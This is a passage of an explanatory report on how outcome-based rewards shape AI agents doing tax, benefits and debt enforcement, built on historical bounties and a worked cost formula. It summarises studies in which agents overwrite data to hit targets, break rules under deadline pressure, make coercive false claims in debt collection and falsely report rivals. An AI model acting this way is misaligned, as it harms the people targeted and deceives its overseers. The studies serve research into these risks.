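# Outcome-based rewards for AI agents with enforcement or compliance authority

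## How enforcers are rewarded, and where an AI agent's reward comes from

An outcome-based reward for enforcement is pay, a training signal or a target that rises with an enforcer's results, such as arrests, fines, refusals or money recovered. In 1699 the English political economist Charles Davenant observed that lawgivers often let private persons profit from penalties "to stir up the People to put the Laws in Execution". *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II*, a law review article, places his remark in a long English and American tradition. AI systems now do part of the enforcing, and the same kinds of reward can be applied to those systems or to the companies that run them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, already uses AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases has not yet assessed the risks, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to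 be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

Enforcement authority is the power to select, investigate, decide against, sanction or collect from people or firms under a rule. The target is the person or firm against whom this power is used. The operator is the agency or company that deploys the AI system and sets its goals and thresholds.

### The stages of enforcement and its two errors

Enforcement has five stages. An agency selects whom to examine from everyone the rule covers, investigates by requesting documents and comparing records, and decides whether the target broke the rule or lacked an entitlement. If so, it imposes a sanction, such as a fine, a refusal or a demand for repayment, and then collects any money owed. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) defines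 regulatory enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting potential violations. That definition omits collection, which is included here because a reward that depends on money recovered becomes payable only at that stage.

Enforcement agencies first used AI to select what to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with automated selection of facilities to inspect, according to Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*. Agencies are now starting to use AI in later stages of enforcement. At the IRS, machine-learning models flag anomalies in tax returns, and a comparison with other data shows which ones carry a high risk of identity theft or fraud. In November 2026 the agency was piloting an AI agent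 to review the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand it to an employee for the decision, as an IRS official explained to Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. The employee still makes the decision, but works from a summary and case file that the agent wrote.

An enforcer can make two kinds of error. A wrongful action is enforcement against a target who complied or was entitled to what they claimed, and a missed violation is a real breach on which the enforcer does not act. With evidence of a given quality, an agency that acts on weaker suspicion misses fewer violations but takes more wrongful actions. Both errors are harmful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates that the government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, a wide range that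 reflects how hard missed violations are to count.

Wrongful actions are also hard to count, because they tend to come to light only when the target objects. The same IRS official told Bracken that the agency is "99% accurate" in stopping attempted refund fraud through identity theft. If that figure is the share of frauds stopped, it doesn't show how many honest filers' refunds the agency held up.

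Rewards for results have the same problem. A reward per fine or per dollar is the same for rightful and wrongful actions until someone overturns the wrongful ones. An investigator earns nothing for correctly leaving a target alone, even though closing the file on an innocent person may be the most valuable thing they do that week.

### Bounties, contingency fees, retained revenue and quotas

A *bounty* is a fixed sum for each successful enforcement action. In the nineteenth century, American prosecutors received a fee for every conviction (Parrillo 2014, *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government*). Once a private enforcer owns a share of a penalty, officials can no longer forgive all of it. In 1791, for example, an informer sued Samuel Dodge, a customs officer who had let a ship unload molasses in the dark. The fine was $400, to be split between the informer and the government.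 Dodge asked President Washington for a pardon, but Treasury lawyers advised that Washington could remit only the government's part.

A *contingency fee* is a percentage of the money an enforcer recovers or saves. From the late 1870s to the 1910s, ten US states, and localities in ten more, approved the use of private investigators known as tax ferrets, who hunted for undeclared intangible property such as mortgages and shares. They searched county, probate and divorce records, and sent spies to shareholders' meetings to record who attended. Their fee was usually capped at between 10 and 25 percent of the tax collected, and occasionally reached 50 percent, according to the journal Tax Notes (2022). Historians often call such percentages bounties too, but the difference from a fixed bounty matters when designing rewards. A fixed sum pays as much for a trivial case as for a grave one, while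 a percentage makes large and easily collected sums worth more.

*Retained revenue* goes to the institution, not to the individual officer. Under American law, money from enforcement belongs to the treasury by default, but statutes make exceptions, which *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (Lemos and Minzner, 2014) traces in detail. For example, a 1996 health insurance law created an account that receives fines and forfeited assets from health care fraud cases, and federal agencies spend the money on further health care enforcement. A 2004 act allowed the IRS to pay private debt collectors up to 25 percent of what they recovered and to keep up to another 25 percent for its own collection work. The private collectors caused a long public dispute, but hardly anyone objected to the IRS's own share. Such arrangements are revenue-linked enforcement, and their total size is unknown. DeMuth and Greve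 (2016) complained in *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government* that no federal body publishes systematic accounts of what agencies raise and how they spend it.

A *numerical quota* is a count that staff must reach in a given period to earn a bonus or promotion, or to keep their jobs. Some employees of the Department of Veterans Affairs received bonuses for reaching performance metrics even as some veterans failed to get timely care. Ariens (2014), in a review of Parrillo's book *Against the Profit Motive*, compares this scandal with the old fee system. The mechanism is the same in an enforcement office, although the department was providing a service rather than punishing anyone.

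Quotas can also be unwritten. Lemos and Minzner point out that dollars are easy to count and compare, so an agency under scrutiny has reason to pursue them even if it keeps none of the money. In a report for 2011, the Massachusetts attorney general advertised more than $400 million in recoveries and savings on a budget of $37 million, a return of roughly ten to one. Lemos and Minzner expect enforcers with such motives to bring more actions, care less about nonmonetary remedies, and compete with one another for lucrative cases. But they accept that a financial stake may be useful where an agency enforces far too little.

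### From fees to salaries

For a long time, American government officials were normally paid by the task. Judges charged fees for transactions in their cases, policemen took rewards for arresting suspects, and government doctors took a fee for each veteran's application they decided. These examples come from the opening of *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), as reproduced by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. David Freeman Engstrom, a professor at Stanford Law School, connects the practice with the absence of a strong central state and a professional civil service.

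Parrillo divides these payments into two kinds. Facilitative payments rewarded an official for doing something the affected person wanted, such as granting citizenship or a homestead. Bounties, in Parrillo's broad sense of the word, rewarded an official for doing something the person would resist. Both led officials to interpret unclear rules in the way that earned them more, with opposite effects. Naturalisation clerks who earned a fee per applicant interpreted the law so as to make citizenship easy, while officers who earned a fee per offender had a financial incentive to find offences.

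Bounties became popular in the middle of the nineteenth century. Until then, unpaid or barely paid neighbours had done most local law enforcement, which worked as long as the community agreed with the law. Then legislatures began to pass permanent excise taxes, much higher property taxes, and bans on alcohol and gambling, which many communities disliked. Part-time officers would not enforce these laws against their own neighbours, so lawmakers offered money to people who would. This produced a great deal of enforcement, but resistance did not fall and may have grown. Lawmakers replaced bounties with salaries in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, though the last tax ferrets held on until about 1940.

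Parrillo gives two reasons why bounties failed. First, an officer paid for each case has a motive never to use discretion to let one go, and a state that never overlooks an offence is hard to live under. Ariens summarises the result as law applied "mercilessly and, in some cases, fraudulently". Second, bounties undermine trust. Tax collection and most other regulation depend on voluntary compliance, and people comply more readily with an authority whose motives look disinterested. Parrillo relies on present-day psychology and sociology for this second reason, so it is an interpretation of the record and less certain than the fact that lawmakers widely tried bounties and abandoned them.

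Tax Notes accepts that the ferrets badly damaged relations between taxpayers and the state but doubts that this caused their downfall. The general property tax was failing anyway, because owners could move intangible wealth out of reach once a ferret had found it. On that view, the ferrets are weak evidence about trust, and tough enforcement is still necessary for compliance.

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued that paying enforcers a salary makes them easy to bribe. An inspector on a flat wage gains nothing from a $1,000 fine, so any bribe below $1,000 leaves both the inspector and the violator better off. If the inspector keeps the fine, no bribe smaller than the fine is worth taking. William Landes and Richard Posner replied that legislatures often set penalties far above the harm so that they need to catch only a few offenders, and that high penalties lead an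 enforcer working for profit to pursue many more. The debate was never settled clearly in favor of salaries. Laws still in force, such as the False Claims Act on fraud against the federal government and California's Proposition 65 on toxic chemicals, reward private people who enforce them, and Parrillo regards the historical case against such incentives as not necessarily decisive.

### Three places where a reward can enter

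Karanicolas adopts the US standards institute NIST's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. An AI agent is a more active kind of AI system, usually built around a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text. Software connects the model to tools such as a wage database, a case file or an outgoing mailbox. Given a goal, the agent takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or reaches a point where a person must act. An agent handling a tax return can request the missing papers, compare them with the employer's records and draft the demand, whereas an older scoring model only gives the return a score.

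A reward for results can shape what an AI agent does through the operator's pay, the agent's training, or a target in its instructions or thresholds, even though the agent itself has no use for a bonus.

An operator's pay can also depend on outcomes. The clearest example comes from American health insurance, where patients often need their insurer's approval before treatment. *Inside the Company Helping America's Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Care* (2024), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, describes EviCore, a company that large insurers hire to make these decisions for more than 100 million people. Under some contracts, EviCore's pay depends on how much it cuts spending on procedures, and it tells insurers that it can return $3 for every $1 they spend on it.

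EviCore's first filter is an algorithm known as "the dial", which scores each request for its chance of approval. The algorithm can approve a request but cannot refuse one. If it finds problems, the request goes to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore can adjust the algorithm to send more requests to review, which raises the chance of denials. In a hypothetical case where the threshold for automatic approval is 70 percent, a request that scores 75 is approved without review. If EviCore raises the threshold to 80, the same request goes to a reviewer.

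This can work without anyone training the scoring model on denials, because the money reaches the people who set the threshold, and the threshold determines what happens to the patient's request. We can't tell from this mechanism how many of EviCore's denials arose this way. Any operator's pay can also influence which cases it feeds into the model, how many human reviewers it employs and how long each reviewer gets per file. An operator's assurance that its model "was never trained on denials" may therefore be true even though the main incentive remains. The reward also lies in the operator's pay in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where the companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim, as Hanson (2026) reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

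Developers train modern AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever led to a high grade more likely. If the grade is the number of dollars a case brings in, training strengthens every habit that raises that number, whether it is reading wage records carefully or sending letters so alarming that people pay what they do not owe. Both are graded alike unless someone checks whether the debt was real. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

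A model also keeps habits from training after the reward scheme that produced them no longer applies. An agency on a fixed budget, with no financial stake in what it recovers, could buy and deploy a model that a debt collector had trained by rewarding recoveries. In a milder variant, an operator runs two versions of an agent side by side and keeps the one that recovers more, selecting the model on results without training it on them.

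Operators can put a target in an agent's written instructions, such as "recover $50,000 this week" or "keep approvals under 60 percent." They can also set it as a number in the surrounding software, such as the level of suspicion that triggers a demand. This pressure can be enough to make an agent break its rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in simulated workplaces, each in two versions. One version directly orders the agent to achieve a performance figure. The other only applies pressure through the figure, so any rule-breaking to reach it is the agent's own choice.

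Across 12 leading language models, agents broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0.0 to 62.8 percent, and most models were at or above 25 percent. These percentages do not forecast how agents would behave in an enforcement agency, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested and the benchmark does not reproduce the work of any particular tax or benefits office. The variation between models is more useful. With a target in their instructions, some models broke rules often and at least one broke none in the tests, so an operator can compare models on this before deploying one.

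### A running example

In this example with invented figures, a benefits agency uses an AI agent to find overpayments and demand the money back. The average demand is for $800, and the operator keeps 20 percent of the money recovered. That share is a contingency fee if the operator is a contractor, or retained revenue if it is the agency itself, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
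|---|---|---|
| R | What the operator keeps from an average demand: 20 percent of $800 | $160 |
| c | Cost of handling one case | $150 with a human officer, $2 with the agent |
| p | Chance that the demand is right, meaning that the target really owes the money | Differs from case to case |
| q | Reversal rate: the share of wrongful actions that are later overturned | Depends on how many targets appeal and how well appeals work |

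The quantity p describes the evidence when the demand goes out, while q is the probability that someone who owed nothing later gets the demand overturned. If q is 0.2, then of every 100 people who receive a wrongful demand, 20 get it overturned and 80 do not, because they either never appealed or appealed and lost. Together, p, q, R and c determine the operator's expected gain from a case.

The agent makes each successful demand more profitable because it costs less than a human officer. The reward is $160 in both cases, under the same rule and with the same targets, but the operator keeps $10 after paying for an officer's work and $158 after paying for the agent's.

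## Deciding which lessons from human enforcers apply to AI agents

In the running example, the agency replaces a human officer with an AI agent and leaves the reward as it was. Anyone who uses the history of fee-paid prosecutors and tax ferrets to forecast what happens next is relying on an argument by analogy:

1. Rewards for results changed what human enforcers did.
2. The reward caused the change, and traits that only people have did not.
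3. An AI agent, or the operator that runs it, responds to reward in a relevantly similar way.
4. So we should expect similar failures when AI agents do the enforcing.

The argument is much easier to accept for the operator than for the agent. A contractor that keeps 20 percent of recoveries is run by people who want more recoveries for the same reasons a tax ferret did, and who control the agent's thresholds and instructions. Even if agents were wholly indifferent to reward, the lessons from human enforcers would still apply to the people in charge of them. It is still unclear whether the agent makes the problem worse or restrains the operator.

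### What rewards changed in people

The evidence that rewards changed behaviour is mostly historical and lacks controlled comparisons. Parrillo provides the best of it by contrasting officers paid per offender, who looked for offences, with naturalisation clerks paid per applicant, who were generous. A general tendency among officials to be severe would not explain the clerks' generosity. Still, legislatures introduced many bounties together with unpopular taxes and bans, so salaried officers enforcing the same laws might have provoked some of the same conflict.

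The money presumably worked in part because officers wanted it, but such payments can also change an enforcement office without changing any individual officer. Tax ferrets whose methods bring in money stay in business and others copy them, while scrupulous ferrets who drop doubtful cases earn too little to continue. Wanting a fee may be peculiar to people, but this kind of selection requires only a variety of methods and a rule that determines which ones survive. Reinforcement learning applies such a rule directly.

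For this reason it matters little whether an agent "really" wants anything. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) claims only that an agent whose prompt and memory refer to its tenure behaves as if it discounts the future, and does not claim that the agent wants tenure or feels loyalty. The test was small, with 60 tasks and two models, and involved no monetary payments.

If a model never sends a false demand during training, however, selection can't strengthen that behavior. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language-model agents to trade and set prices in simulated markets. The agents learned what their training rivals rewarded, but only if it was something they readily tried. Still, training involves so many attempts that a habit that is rare at the start can grow.

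### Kolt's objection, and a reply

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of controlling people who act for others will work on AI agents. In economics, the standard remedy for disloyalty is incentive design, which means arranging pay so that the person doing a task gains when the person who delegated it (the principal) gains. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to. A developer could program an agent to care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver observes that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve.

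Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has a bad motive, but an AI agent often fails because it cannot do the task, especially if the task is unlike its training data. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), for example, an agent reviewed 60 cases that a conventional classifier had already scored. The classifier decided 43 correctly and the agent 39. The agent often wrote a coherent rationale even when it changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, so an official who read only the rationale would have had little warning of the error. The study did not vary any reward, so it is unclear whether better incentives would have helped.

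Kolt also worries about monitoring. Principals rarely have full information even about human agents. AI agents may work too fast and on too many cases for people to follow, and may take steps that nobody predicted. Asking people to supervise systems built to outperform them is also somewhat circular.

These are good reasons to doubt that an agency can control an agent by rewarding it, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a bad reward will do harm. If a system maximises whatever it is programmed to maximise, one programmed to maximise recoveries will do so without the professional conscience that can restrain a human enforcer, unless someone has trained in a substitute.

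One reply to Kolt is that a reward function is easier to inspect and change than a human motive. An agency can read the formula that graded a model, see that it counted recoveries but not accuracy, and rewrite it, whereas it can't directly observe whether a fee influenced an inspector's decision. It can also run the same agent on the same file with and without a target, which is impossible with a human officer, who would remember the first attempt.

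The reply holds only for someone who can see the reward formula, and an agency that buys a finished model may never see it. Even someone who has the formula can't tell from it what the model learned. In the market experiments, the same outcomes could come from agents that punished undercutting or from agents that were only deterred from it, and the researchers had to force deviations to tell them apart. An operator should therefore both inspect the reward and test the model's behaviour.

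### Agents under performance targets

Li's benchmark includes an example of an agent breaking a rule to reach a target. The agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. The database contained 30 eligible patients and 25 others whose laboratory value, 10.5, was just above the cut-off of 10.0. One model decided without evidence that these 25 values were probably data entry errors and overwrote them all.

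The researchers later asked each model to grade its own runs, and seven of the eleven models that had broken constraints judged at least 82 percent of those runs unethical, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these violations. Models' behavior also depended heavily on their role. They manipulated data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent when doing nearly the same task for a grant renewal. Good behavior in one role is therefore weak evidence of good behavior in another. Newer versions were not reliably safer. Across nine product families, the rate of violations fell in five and rose in four, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT rose from 6.3 percent in version 5.1 to 21.2 percent in version 5.5.

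Both versions of each scenario contain the performance figure, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agents would break rules without it. A financial goal alone does not necessarily lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running simulated coffee businesses were free to maximise net income with no set target, and the researchers observed no misconduct.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a related pressure, the instruction to finish a task. In its 97 workplace scenarios, an agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim on hold for a fraud review. When the rules were written in an internal document, agents broke them in 32.2 percent of runs across 12 open models. That rose to 43.6 percent when the software instructed the agents to see the task through and prompted them again whenever they stopped.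 When the user stated the same rules in the task instruction, the rates were 4.7 percent without this pressure and 8.5 percent with it.

Under this pressure, 98.3 percent of violations of rules found in documents came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. This matters for enforcement because the rules that protect those under investigation, such as what counts as evidence and how long they have to answer, are usually in a manual, while the number the agent has to hit is in the prompt.

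Putting more pressure on agents to meet a target may not help them meet it. In *EAIR* (2026), agents from ten models handled customer contacts with a $40 quarterly cap on compensation. Stronger pressure to meet a service target raised mean payments from $62.83 to $71.96, but success on the target stayed at 7.3 percent. The sample was only 60 episodes, and the stronger condition changed the wording, the dashboard and the manager's warnings together, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

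*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) comes closer to the economics of enforcement. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, were told to keep costs down, and chose a vendor for toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000 and favoured certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size and likelihood of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times.

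The models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, most models complied every time. Mentioning a small fine often lowered compliance. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent when the prompt added a $2,400 fine and said an audit was unlikely, then returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and an audit likely. People can react the same way. In a study of daycare centres, parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price.

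Pressure from inside the company had even larger effects. A board policy that put cost first reduced five of the models to between 0 and 4 percent compliance. An urgent deadline was worse still, cutting every model to 9 percent or lower when the rule was stated as plain information with a small fine attached. An instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user asked helped every model, but only one recovered fully from the deadline. In 96 percent of violations, the agent mentioned the regulation somewhere in its stated reasoning, a record that corrupt human inspectors seldom leave.

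A bribe offered to the agent itself works differently. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), agents played a senior associate at an audit firm who estimated a figure in a client's accounts and was then told, without new evidence, that it was too high or too low. The agents revised their estimates when the objection came from the partner in charge, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they did not when it came from the client's chief financial officer. When the partner or the client also offered a career benefit, the agents revised less and called the offer a threat to their independence. Evidence on human auditors is mixed. In earlier experiments, they were more willing to approve misstated accounts when a superior told them to, but career concerns have sometimes made them more cautious.

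Wang's result supports Kolt on one point, since a personal reward did not tempt these agents. It also suggests that an operator who wants more demands sent doesn't need to offer a reward and can ask for them in the prompt. A cost policy from the board was enough to change the behavior of purchasing agents, and an objection alone from the partner in charge was enough to change that of audit agents.

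### Agents with power over other people

The experiments above mostly test whether agents obey rules rather than how they enforce them. A purchasing assistant that ignores an environmental rule is more like a violator than an inspector, and an agent that departs from a procedure to meet a numerical target might still refuse to accuse an innocent person.

The nearest test of that is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which tested 18 models acting for companies in eight kinds of dispute, including health insurance claims, security deposits and debt collection. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and scored only the cases it answered correctly. They then gave it a private business reason to prefer the outcome that suited the company, without mentioning lying. On average, the models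 made false claims in about 24 to 25 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. When the researchers explicitly ordered the models to deny the entitlement and invent a reason, the average rose to about 69 percent.

Debt collection resembles the running example most closely. Of the lies the researchers classified in that setting, with and without an explicit order, 86 percent involved coercion and 63 percent involved false facts. The customers were simulated, and a lie in conversation does not always end in a wrongful payment. But these agents had shown that they knew the right answer, and many still gave the wrong one, so Kolt's point about competence cannot explain all the harm an agent might do.

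The same researchers also trained a few open-weight models, rather than only prompting them. Training the models to favour the company did not significantly increase the false claims they made when given an incentive, while training them to be honest reduced such claims. This is the best evidence against assuming that every outcome reward corrupts the model it trains. But the training was small in scale, and a commercial developer can do far more of it.

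In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let any agent remove a competitor immediately by reporting it for breaking the rules. Half the agents came from a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to the task. In simulated social media marketing and chatbot competition, where accusing any rival was useful to them, these agents reported rivals who had done nothing wrong, and honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In a simulated fishery, where rivals who overfished reduced everyone's catch, most of the same agents' reports were accurate.

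Removing a rival is a private gain from enforcement, though not a bounty, and an agent that reports falsely to get it is much like an informer who profits from any conviction. The agents trained on sound advice and secure code mostly reported honestly in the same markets, so the opportunity alone was not enough to make false reporting common. The mechanism's design also mattered. When the researchers tracked each agent's reliability and raised the penalty for repeated false reports, their best version removed about half as many honest agents while removing dishonest ones at the same rate.

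Agents also punish the wrong targets when they gain nothing by it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four decided how much to put into a common pot and could punish one another. The option to punish raised final contributions by about twelve tokens when humans played, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens when AI agents played. The agents tended to punish the most conspicuous contributors, and they were not retaliating for earlier punishment. The history of bounties gives no reason to expect this error, and removing the reward would not fix it.

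None of these experiments both gives an agent a share of the fines and counts the innocent people it pursues, so the evidence that agents will fail in the way paid human enforcers did is still indirect.

### Cheap cases, identical copies and missing restraints

Some differences between agents and officers, most plainly cost, do not depend on how the agent responds to reward. In the running example, a human officer costs the operator $150 a case, so at a 20 percent share the operator loses money on any demand below $750. With an agent at $2 a case, it breaks even at $10. A $60 overpayment that no office would have pursued now brings the operator $12 if the target pays.

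In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become enforcers of law, with superhuman capacities that both strengthen and undermine institutions based on the rule of law. The extreme case is near-total enforcement, in which an agency acts on almost every violation it could detect. Fewer violations would then go unpunished, and an agency that checks everyone would not need to choose targets on a hunch. But much of the leniency people are used to existed because officers' time was expensive. The high penalties that Landes and Posner described also become far too heavy when an agent catches nearly every offender.

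Copies of one AI model are likely to misread a rule in the same way, and another copy assigned to check their work may well make the same error. Human officers misread rules in many different ways, so a colleague who reads the rule correctly may notice the mistake. However, a single correction to the model reaches every copy at once, which a training course for officers can't do.

Fatigue, concern for professional standing and shame at ruining a neighbour over a technicality can also restrain an officer, but not an agent. Training and instruction can restrain an agent, and the results for the best models show that these sometimes work very well. Li found no violations in 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.7, though with 40 scenarios the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 percent.

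The usual arguments for outcome rewards also weaken when the enforcer is an AI agent. Lawmakers used bounties to get unpopular laws enforced, and Becker and Stigler favoured them as a guard against bribery. An agent doesn't need a fee to open a file and can't take a bribe, although the employee who sets its thresholds can. A share of recoveries may still persuade an operator to invest in better detection. Putting the same reward into the agent's training or instructions carries most of the risks seen with human enforcers, and achieves little that a plain instruction to find real overpayments would not.

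### Which human findings carry over

| Finding about human enforcers | How far it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome pay produces more cases | Strongly | People at the operator want the money, and each case costs them far less |
| Enforcers paid by results seldom let a case go | Strongly | Small cases become profitable, and an agent shows leniency only if someone builds it in |
| Staff yield to pressure from superiors | Strongly | Audit agents changed their estimates for a partner who offered no evidence |
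| Enforcers bend rules to reach a target | Strongly for many models, weakly for the best | Violation rates ran from zero to 62.8 percent under the same targets |
| Enforcers accuse innocent people for private gain | Weakly | The clearest false accusations came from agents that researchers had trained or told to misbehave |
| Replacing fees with fixed pay removes the motive | Weakly | It changes the operator's motive, but a model keeps habits from training |
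| Enforcement for profit damages public trust | Weakly | This depends on how people see the operator, and none of the experiments measured it |
| Personal gain sways the individual enforcer | Not at all, on present evidence | An offer of career benefits made audit agents more resistant |
| Outcome pay buys effort and prevents bribery | Not at all for the agent | It works without pay and cannot pocket a bribe, though the operator's staff can |
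| Fatigue, shame and professional standing limit abuse | Not at all | Training, instructions and outside checks have to take their place |

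## Estimating how many wrongful actions a reward will produce

The operator's profit is $10 a case with a human officer and $158 with the AI agent if it keeps its share of every demand. A clawback in the contract would require the operator to return its share whenever a target gets the demand overturned. This would give the operator some financial reason to care whether its demands are right, and the strength of that incentive can be calculated with a short formula.

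### The expected gain from one case

The operator keeps R when the demand is right, and also when it is wrongful but nobody overturns it. It pays c either way. In the symbols of the running example, its expected gain is therefore

G = pR + (1 − p)(1 − q)R − c

which simplifies to

G = R[1 − (1 − p)q] − c

The operator loses its reward only when a demand is wrong and gets overturned, which happens with probability (1 − p)q.

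When q is 0.1 and an officer handles each case at a cost of $150, the operator breaks even on average at a p of 0.375, making money on stronger cases and losing it on weaker ones. With an agent, which costs $2 a case, the expected gain is $160 × 0.9 − $2, or $142, even if p is zero, meaning that the operator knows the target owes nothing.

A demand known to be wrong stops being profitable once the reversal rate reaches 1 − c/R, which is 6.25 percent with the officer and 98.75 percent with the agent. With the agent, an appeals system would have to reverse nearly every wrongful demand before the clawback alone discouraged the operator from sending them.

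Even with human staff, cost deterred wrongful demands in the example only because an officer's time cost nearly as much as the reward. If the reversal rate fell to 5 percent, the operator would gain $2 from a demand that its officer knew to be wrong. Such demands would also be profitable at the original reversal rate if the operator's share doubled to 40 percent of the money.

The formula assumes that every target pays in full unless the demand is overturned, that the operator faces no penalty or lost contract for being wrong, and that the officer has no scruples. If targets often fail to pay, R should be the average amount the operator keeps. The formula also leaves out the harm to the target, because the operator doesn't bear it.

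### What the cost of labour filtered out

Suppose an operator that cared only about money were offered a free and perfect test of who owed money. With human officers, it would accept the test, because each wrongful demand brings in $144 on average after reversals and costs $150 to handle, so dropping one saves $6. With the agent, it would refuse the test, because dropping a wrongful demand loses $142.

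To forecast how many wrongful actions a reward will produce, an agency needs to know how strong its cases are. Suppose it has 1,000 flagged cases at three levels of strength. The figures are again invented, with q at 0.1.

| Files | Chance that a demand is right | Gain per case with an officer | Gain per case with the agent | Wrongful demands if the operator pursues them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
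| 400 strong | 0.9 | $8.40 | $156.40 | 40 |
| 300 doubtful | 0.5 | $2.00 | $150.00 | 150 |
| 300 weak | 0.1 | −$4.40 | $143.60 | 270 |

With officers, the operator pursues the strong and doubtful files and sends 700 demands, of which 190 are wrongful. With the agent, it pursues every file and sends 1,000 demands, of which 460 are wrongful. Of the 300 extra demands, 30 recover real overpayments and 270 go to people who owed nothing.

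The same method works with real files. An agency finds the weakest case the agent would gain from pursuing under the old reward and the weakest under the new one, then adds up the chances of being wrong for the files in between. Estimating p for weak files is the difficult part. An agency that never pursued them has no record of how they would have turned out, so someone has to investigate a sample.

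Counting only reversals greatly understates the number of wrongful demands. At q = 0.1, targets overturn 19 of the officers' 700 demands and 46 of the agent's 1,000. The operator could truthfully announce that more than 95 percent of the agent's demands stood, although 46 percent of them were wrong. Dividing the 46 reversals by 0.1 gives the true number of wrongful demands, 460, but this requires an independent measurement of q.

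### Why payment by the fine leads to too much enforcement

The table covers errors, but an enforcer who made none could still enforce too much. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) bases its reply to Becker and Stigler on this point. If a theft does $10 of harm, the state could catch every thief and fine each one $10, or catch one in a hundred and fine that one $1,000. A thief who weighs the odds expects to pay $10 either way, but the second policy needs far fewer police.

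A public agency can stick to the second policy because it doesn't have to respond to a $1,000 fine by trying harder to catch offenders. An enforcer who keeps the fine will spend up to $1,000 to catch someone who did $10 of harm. In the model, competing enforcers keep adding resources until the average cost of a conviction equals the fine. Cheaper labour therefore increases the share of offenders caught, just as a higher fine would. If an agency brings in a $2 agent without changing fines or the operator's share, enforcement should grow even if the law and the public's conduct stay the same.

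A sole contractor would limit its enforcement somewhat, because it loses income from every offender it deters. Landes and Posner show that it would still enforce more than is ideal. However, they compare it with an ideal public agency, and they say they haven't shown that real public agencies are better than private enforcers.

Landes and Posner describe how the IRS repeatedly told the congressional subcommittee that funds it that extra spending on enforcement would bring in far more than it cost, and repeatedly failed to get the money. They see this as a sensible limit on enforcement, because an agency funded up to the point where the last dollar just paid for itself would behave like a private enforcer. An AI agent that cuts the cost of a case from $150 to $2 removes that limit without any vote on the budget.

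Leniency also limits enforcement. Legislators can't foresee every situation, so most rules forbid some conduct that nobody meant to forbid. Police overlook minor traffic offences, and building inspectors ignore code provisions that would stop construction in cities altogether. A private enforcer would act on every breach where enforcement brought in more money than it cost.

Landes and Posner worry less about innocent targets than the formula would warrant. They accept that an enforcer paid per conviction could fabricate offences or prosecute the wrong person. But they expect framing people to be a poor investment, because the side with the truth usually gets more for each dollar it spends on a case. They also see no good reason to expect more such abuse from private enforcers than from public ones. Under the proposal they were answering, an enforcer who lost would also have to pay the defendant's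 legal expenses.

That reassurance depends on a contest in court. Nobody contests a demand for $800 in overpaid benefits unless the target appeals, and until then the operator doesn't have to prove anything. Landes and Posner's reasoning is still useful to a designer. In their model, the innocent were protected because the enforcer had to spend money on each case and risked losing it.

### Evidence from traffic tickets

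Traffic policing is a good place to measure how enforcers respond to money, because an officer who stops a speeding driver can often choose between a fine and a warning. *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2007) examines speeding stops in Massachusetts, outside Boston, in April and May 2001. Towns there keep half the money from traffic fines. State law limits how fast they can raise property taxes unless voters approve an exception, so a failed vote leaves a town short of money.

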